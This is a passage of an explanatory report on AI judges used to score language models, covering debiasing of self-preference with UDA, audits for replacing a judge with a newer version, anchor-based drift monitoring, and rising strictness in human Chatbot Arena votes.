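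### Correcting the scores with UDA

*UDA* (short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) leaves the judge's instructions alone and adjusts its ratings. It starts from Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins a comparison and fall when it loses:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the two models' current ratings, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. UDA then works as follows:

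1. For each question, the judge writes its own answer as well as comparing two other answers.
2. A program turns all three answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and style, and measures how similar they are to one another.
3. A small neural network uses these measurements to choose a new K and to replace the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1.
4. During training, the network adjusts its choices to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings. It uses no human verdicts.

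Suppose two models have equal ratings, so the expected result is 0.5, and K is 32. A win normally adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. If the network lowers K to 20 and replaces the win's score of 1 with 0.7, the model gains only 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points.

The published list of inputs to the network doesn't include the judge's verdict. If the list is complete, the corrected rating depends on how the judge writes but not on which answer it chose, though the released code may work differently.

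The researchers trained UDA on comparisons of ten models, which also served as the judges, and tested it on 100 new questions with human verdicts. Before UDA's correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above, so the correction reduced the largest overrating much more than the largest underrating.

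UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ones from 0.65 to 0.81. But simply averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them. UDA might help when only one of those judges is available for new questions, but the test covered the same ten models, so it doesn't show how the correction would affect a new generation.

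UDA's main weakness is that the consensus may be wrong. If most of the judges favor long answers, UDA can pull an accurate judge toward their mistake, as the researchers acknowledge. In their simplified mathematical account, each judge's error moves toward the average error, which brings the judges closer together but leaves the average error unchanged.

When they removed the information about the judge's own answer in one of their experiments, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but the judges' average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the uncorrected figure. Agreement between corrected judges is therefore poor evidence that the correction worked.

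### One ranking or a trend

A remedy can reduce a judge's bias and still make the measured trend across generations less accurate. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to the score of every generation in its own family, and a remedy removes none of this bonus from the first generation, 1 point from the second and all 3 from the third.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
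| True quality | 60 | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| Judge without the remedy | 63 | 67 | 71 | 4 |
| Judge with the remedy | 63 | 66 | 68 | 2.5 |

The average bias falls from 3 points to 1.7, but the judge now understates the family's progress. The hiring, rubric and UDA experiments did not test their remedies on successive generations, so this could still happen despite the average reductions they found. The instruction affected Llama and DeepSeek very differently, so it is hard to assume that it would affect every generation equally.

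Rubrics can distort a trend even if the judge's false-pass rate stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of the criteria a model fails and makes no other errors. A model that fails 30% of the criteria gets 6 extra points, while a successor that fails 10% gets 2. The measured gain is 16 points instead of 20.

For a one-off ranking, the content-only instruction is worth trying because it takes almost no effort. A rubric is a reasonable replacement for direct comparisons, and a program should check every criterion it can. If other competent judges are available, averaging their ratings is simpler than UDA and better supported by evidence. Adding weak judges just to dilute a biased one is a poor choice because they can make good and bad answers look more alike.

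UDA and rewording are unsafe for measuring a trend unless the evaluator has tested them on every generation, since both depend on the text of the answers and may affect each generation differently. Dropping disputed criteria is also unsafe if the evaluator does it separately for each release. A fixed instruction or rubric is easier to defend, but the evaluator should apply it to the stored answers of every generation and compare the results with human ratings or an answer key on a sample from each. The evaluator should report the uncorrected scores alongside the corrected ones. If the two sets show different trends and the evaluator can't tell from the sample which is right, the evaluator should not claim a rate of progress.

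## Replacing a judge during a long series of evaluations

When the same panel scores every model generation, the severity of its judges cancels out when comparing them, but few panels can stay the same for years. Developers replace their models within months. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026. An evaluator who uses a judge through its developer's service loses access when the developer withdraws the model. Open models are safer because the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights.

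Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate as the answers it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM Judges* (2025), Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges on some models' mathematics answers and tested them on answers from older and newer models. Most had trouble with the newer models' answers but handled the older models' answers more easily. This may not apply to general-purpose judges that are prompted without fine-tuning, but it is a good reason to retest an old judge on each new generation of models.

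### Origin, order and resolution

A new version of a judge can differ from the old one in three ways, which Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate with a simple model. A judge rates an answer on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds an offset:

total = weighted sum of the ratings + offset

It then converts the total into a score.

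If only the offset changes, every total moves by the same amount, which shifts the origin of the scale. A change of leniency in the earlier score model has this effect. If the weights change, some answers swap places in the ranking. If the conversion from totals to scores becomes so flat that different totals get almost the same score, the judge has lost resolution.

The following scores are invented.

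| Answer | Old judge | New judge, origin moved | New judge, order changed | New judge, resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| S | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

All three new judges average 1 point more than the old one, so the averages alone can't show which change has happened. Subtracting 1 point fully corrects the first new judge's scores, but the second still ranks P above Q, and the third still gives every answer the same score.

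A more complicated formula would not help if the new judge ranks answers in a different order. Suppose the old judge counts soundness twice and novelty once, and the new judge does the reverse. An answer rated 2 on both criteria gets 6 from each judge. An answer rated 1 for soundness and 4 for novelty gets 6 from the old judge and 9 from the new one. The old judge scored these two answers equally, so no formula based on its scores can recover the difference, and the new judge has to score the old answers.

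### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals drawn from machine learning conference submissions. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed, and 24 that they call natural. The judges also scored a pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral).

| Old and new judge | Average shift on anchors | Average shift on pool | Rank agreement (τ) | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
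|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Kendall's τ is 1 when two judges put all the proposals in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

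Two of the three judges became more lenient on average, and Gemma's shift on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero. These results contradict a common assumption that newer judges are always harsher.

Qwen mainly shifted the scale's zero point. When Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones on 40 or more proposals from the pool, it typically removed about four-fifths of the average shift in the remaining proposals. However, a line fitted on the whole pool reduced the spread of the individual shifts by less than 8%. An evaluator could use such a conversion to connect the averages of two series, but not to predict the score the new judge would give a particular answer.

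The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order from the old one. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These shifts mostly cancelled out, so the average changed little. If a developer's early models gave weak answers and its later ones gave strong answers, a judge that changed in this way would make the developer's progress look faster than the old judge did.

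The new Gemma may well be the better judge. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator could reasonably switch to it, but would have to rescore the old answers with it.

The new version of Mistral no longer distinguished between most proposals in its scores, giving 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects still helped to separate clean proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same version worked normally on 48 short programs, half of them with bugs. The failure therefore came from the combination of model, prompt and task, and an evaluator should not use that combination.

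Some reordering happens even when the version stays the same, because a judge's scores vary between runs. Zhang and Yang measured this by having every judge score its pool again. Changing versions replaced more of the top 30% than rerunning the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

A newer model might also score differently just because it knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, but this barely narrowed the gap between old and new. Another model had extracted these facts from the proposals, so an expert's notes might have had more effect.

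### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose running a check of about 200 judge calls before the new judge scores anything important. The old and new judges each score the anchors several times, and the evaluator asks three questions in order.

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? The evaluator should not use it if more than half its scores fall on one value, or if its average scores for clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations.
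2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a rerun, the evaluator should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the acceptance line, the evaluator should fit a conversion on the anchors.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention and made them formal only after they had data from the open models, so they then tested the audit on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each scored the 48 anchors three times (288 calls in total). GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter but still separated clean proposals from flawed ones. The two versions disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors, so the audit recommended a conversion. On the pool of 220 proposals, they disagreed about 33%, far more than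 the anchors had indicated, and the conversion reduced this to 19%.

The question about order needs a better threshold. Taken literally, it would require rescoring for all three open pairs, including Qwen, and for the GPT pair. The two GPT versions had a rank agreement of 0.85 with each other, and of 0.89 and 0.92 with themselves. The tests on commercial models applied only the thresholds for resolution and origin. An evaluator should decide in advance how large a drop in agreement would matter for the comparison.

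Which anchors are used matters more than how many there are. About 24 were enough to reproduce the full audit's verdict for the healthy open judges, as long as they included clean and flawed examples in fixed proportions. When Zhang and Yang drew 8 anchors without regard to type, they couldn't calculate the separation in 62% of draws. The anchors also have to come from the task the judge will be used for, as Mistral's normal performance on code shows.

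*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 tests of whether the next larger or newer judge was more accurate. The only statistically clear gain was from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on two of the four datasets. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

### The same papers under five versions of Claude

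Guo found a much larger shift between current commercial models. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The models used the official review form, which has ratings from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

On the main sample of 24 papers, the share that each version of Claude Opus accepted was:

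| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |

Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The sample is small, and the figure for Opus 4.6 covers only 22 papers, but a larger test found a difference in the same direction. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

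Instructions did not remove the difference. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

Much of this looks like a uniform shift in the ratings. The models also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, and on another 57 papers the two versions' estimates correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the versions probably also rank papers somewhat differently. When each version accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using the raw ratings. Accepting the top 30% didn't clearly bring either version closer to the human ratings.

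### Swapping the critiques

Opus 5.5 might find more faults in a paper than Opus 4.6, or might give a lower rating for the same faults. To separate these possibilities, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers. Each version then rated the papers from its own critiques and from the other version's, without seeing the papers. The table combines the results from the test's two groups of papers.

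| Critique written by | Accepted by Opus 4.6 | Accepted by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | about 49% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique lowered the acceptance rate by 28 percentage points when Opus 4.6 was the rater and by about 42 when Opus 5.5 was. The average effect of changing the critique was 35 points. Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 had a higher acceptance rate than Opus 4.6, by 14 points on average.

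The rest of the difference appears when a version writes a full review. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of these papers in its full reviews but only 28% from its own critiques, a gap of 37 points. Opus 5.5 accepted 14% and 7%, a gap of 7 points. The gap shrank by 30 points, and the three parts add up to the total change between the versions: −35 + 14 − 30 = −51 points.

If self-preference explained the effect of the critiques, that effect should change when neither version does the rating. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol rate both sets. This model comes from another developer and had written none of the critiques, so it had none of its own to favor. The acceptance rate again fell by 35 points, so the likely cause is the text of the critiques.

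The test doesn't fully rule out self-preference. If each version rated its own critiques higher, the fall would be larger with Opus 4.6 as the rater than with Opus 5.5. It was smaller with Opus 4.6 when the raters saw only the critiques. But when they also saw the papers, 22 in all, the fall was 50 points with Opus 4.6 and 23 with Opus 5.5, and Guo reports no outside rater for that condition. The judges were also reviewing researchers' papers, so the experiment can't show whether either version favors answers written by Claude.

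The wording of the critiques explains only part of the effect. After another model rewrote them in neutral language, the fall was still 24 points. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. The newer version seems to have found many more faults, with only a slightly larger share unsupported.

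Zhang and Yang found something similar by having another model compare the old and new judges' explanations. Among proposals whose score changed by at least a point, the assessment stayed the same in only 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most cases, the new version had assessed the proposal differently as well as using the scale differently.

### Scoring with both judges before the change

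An evaluator can prepare for a change of judge by storing the answers from every past generation, along with the questions and the judge's exact prompt and settings. While the old judge is still available, both judges should score the same stored answers. Each judge should score at least some of them twice, to measure how much its scores vary between runs of the same version.

The answers in the overlap should cover every generation and family in the series and range from poor to excellent, because a conversion fitted on a narrow range of scores can be inaccurate for other answers. In Zhang and Yang's study, the old Gemma gave all 48 anchors scores between 6 and 8. A conversion fitted on 24 of them stretched each point of difference on the old scale into 2.5 points on the new one, and it made the average error much larger when they applied it to other proposals.

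Before rescaling any scores, the evaluator should check whether the new judge distinguishes answers as finely as the old one and ranks them in the same order, because even an invalid conversion produces plausible numbers. If the scores have only shifted by a constant, the evaluator can fit a conversion on some of the answers that both judges scored and test it on the rest. If the order has changed, the evaluator should have the new judge rescore every stored answer and publish a new series from the beginning. The evaluator should keep the old series available so that readers can see whether the measured rate of progress depends on the judge.

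If the old answers no longer exist, the evaluator should mark a break in the series and make no claim about progress across it. Replacing the judges on an outside panel one at a time also helps, because the remaining judges score answers both before and after each change.

A new judge can also introduce a new bias toward its own model family. To detect it, outside judges have to score the same answers as the old and new judges.

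### When the anchors come from one family

Suppose an evaluator tracks two model families, A and B. Their first models, A1 and B1, are equally good, and their second models, A2 and B2, are each 4 points better. The old judge favored neither family. The new judge scores all answers 3 points lower, but it is related to family A and adds 3 points back to that family's answers. All the anchors are answers from A1.

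| Answers | Old judge | New judge | Average of outside judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (anchors) | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| B1 | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| A2 | not scored | 64 | 59 |
| B2 | not scored | 61 | 59 |

Both judges give the anchors 60, because the new severity and the new bonus cancel out. If the anchors' order is also unchanged, the evaluator sees no problem in the audit. The evaluator then continues the old series with the new scores and reports that family A gained 4 points and family B gained 1, although both gained 4.

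Adding B1's answers to the anchors would reveal the problem only if the evaluator calculated the shift for each family separately. The shifts are 0 for A and −3 for B, so with equal numbers of anchors from each family, the average shift would be −1.5 points. Adding 1.5 points to all the new scores would give gains of 5.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which is still wrong. The difference between the two shifts means that one of the two judges treats the families differently. It is probably the new judge, because the outside judges rate A1 and B1 equally.

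Even anchors from both families can fail to reveal a bonus that applies only to later models. If the new judge added 3 points to A1 but 5 to A2, the anchors would look the same as before, and family A would appear to gain 6 points, while the outside judges would still measure a gain of 4. The evaluator therefore has to add answers from each new generation to the overlap set and compare the gains measured by the new judge and the outside judges.

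### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

An overlap period is possible only when the evaluator knows that the judge is about to change, but a developer can update a model without changing its name. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) considers a company that uses an AI judge to monitor a product continuously. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher.

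Li's method mixes anchors that people have already labeled into the monitoring. After every few product answers, the current judge rescores one anchor, and a program records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. The anchors and labels never change, so any shift in these gaps must come from a change in the judge, not the product.

To decide when the gaps have shifted, the program keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the total by:

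1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap)

The program chooses the size of the bet before it sees the anchor. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the total has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it. If the judge becomes harsher and the current gap is always 0.1 below the usual one, a bet of 1 makes the total grow by 10% with each anchor, and it passes 100 after 49 anchors. With five scoring criteria, the program needs ten such totals, one for each direction of change in each criterion, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

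A second monitor tracks the product's own scores. If it raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window, before attributing the change in scores to the product. If the anchor alarm comes first or within the window, the method attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. But the new judge was more lenient, so it couldn't have caused a false alarm about falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With a guard window of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

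In half of those runs, the product had also become worse. The method is designed to attribute the problem to the judge in such cases, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. The company still has to test the product again after dealing with the judge.

The method needs many anchors. These results came from using 200, with one rescored for every five product answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every twenty answers, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs. In a simulation with a much harsher judge, the method with the smaller set detected the change so slowly that it attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every anchor would be worse, because it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

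Human-labeled anchors can show that a judge has changed between releases, but they can't detect a new bonus for a generator that isn't represented among them. For example, a generator trained on the judge's outputs could receive a bonus while every anchor score stayed the same.

### Human standards also change

Li's method assumes that the human labels remain valid, but people's standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters there can choose one of the two answers, call a tie or say that both are bad.

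For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

Changes in who voted don't fully explain the rise, because the rise also appeared among repeat votes from the same network address. Harder questions could be another explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't have the text of the questions, but they had labels for features such as language and difficulty. Controlling for these features barely changed the trend, and the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English questions. Some unmeasured change in the questions may have contributed, but rising standards seem to be the main cause.

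People's choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. Such choices are therefore a safer long-term standard than labels such as "acceptable" or "bad".

Chen and colleagues used the unchanged models to correct for the rising standard. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the share for the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For example, if the share rises from 15% to 22% over six months for other unchanged models and from 14% to 24% for the model in question, the correction removes 7 of the 10 points, and only the remaining 3 could mean that the model itself has become worse.

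An evaluator who ignores this drift could mistake it for favoritism. Suppose people gave an old generation an average of 70 in 2024. The new generation would have scored 74 by the same standard, but people in 2026 are 3 points stricter and give it 71. A fair judge that scores the two generations 70 and 74 would then appear to favor the newer one by 3 points. The evaluator can avoid this error by having the same people rate both generations' answers in the same period, mixed together and without model names.
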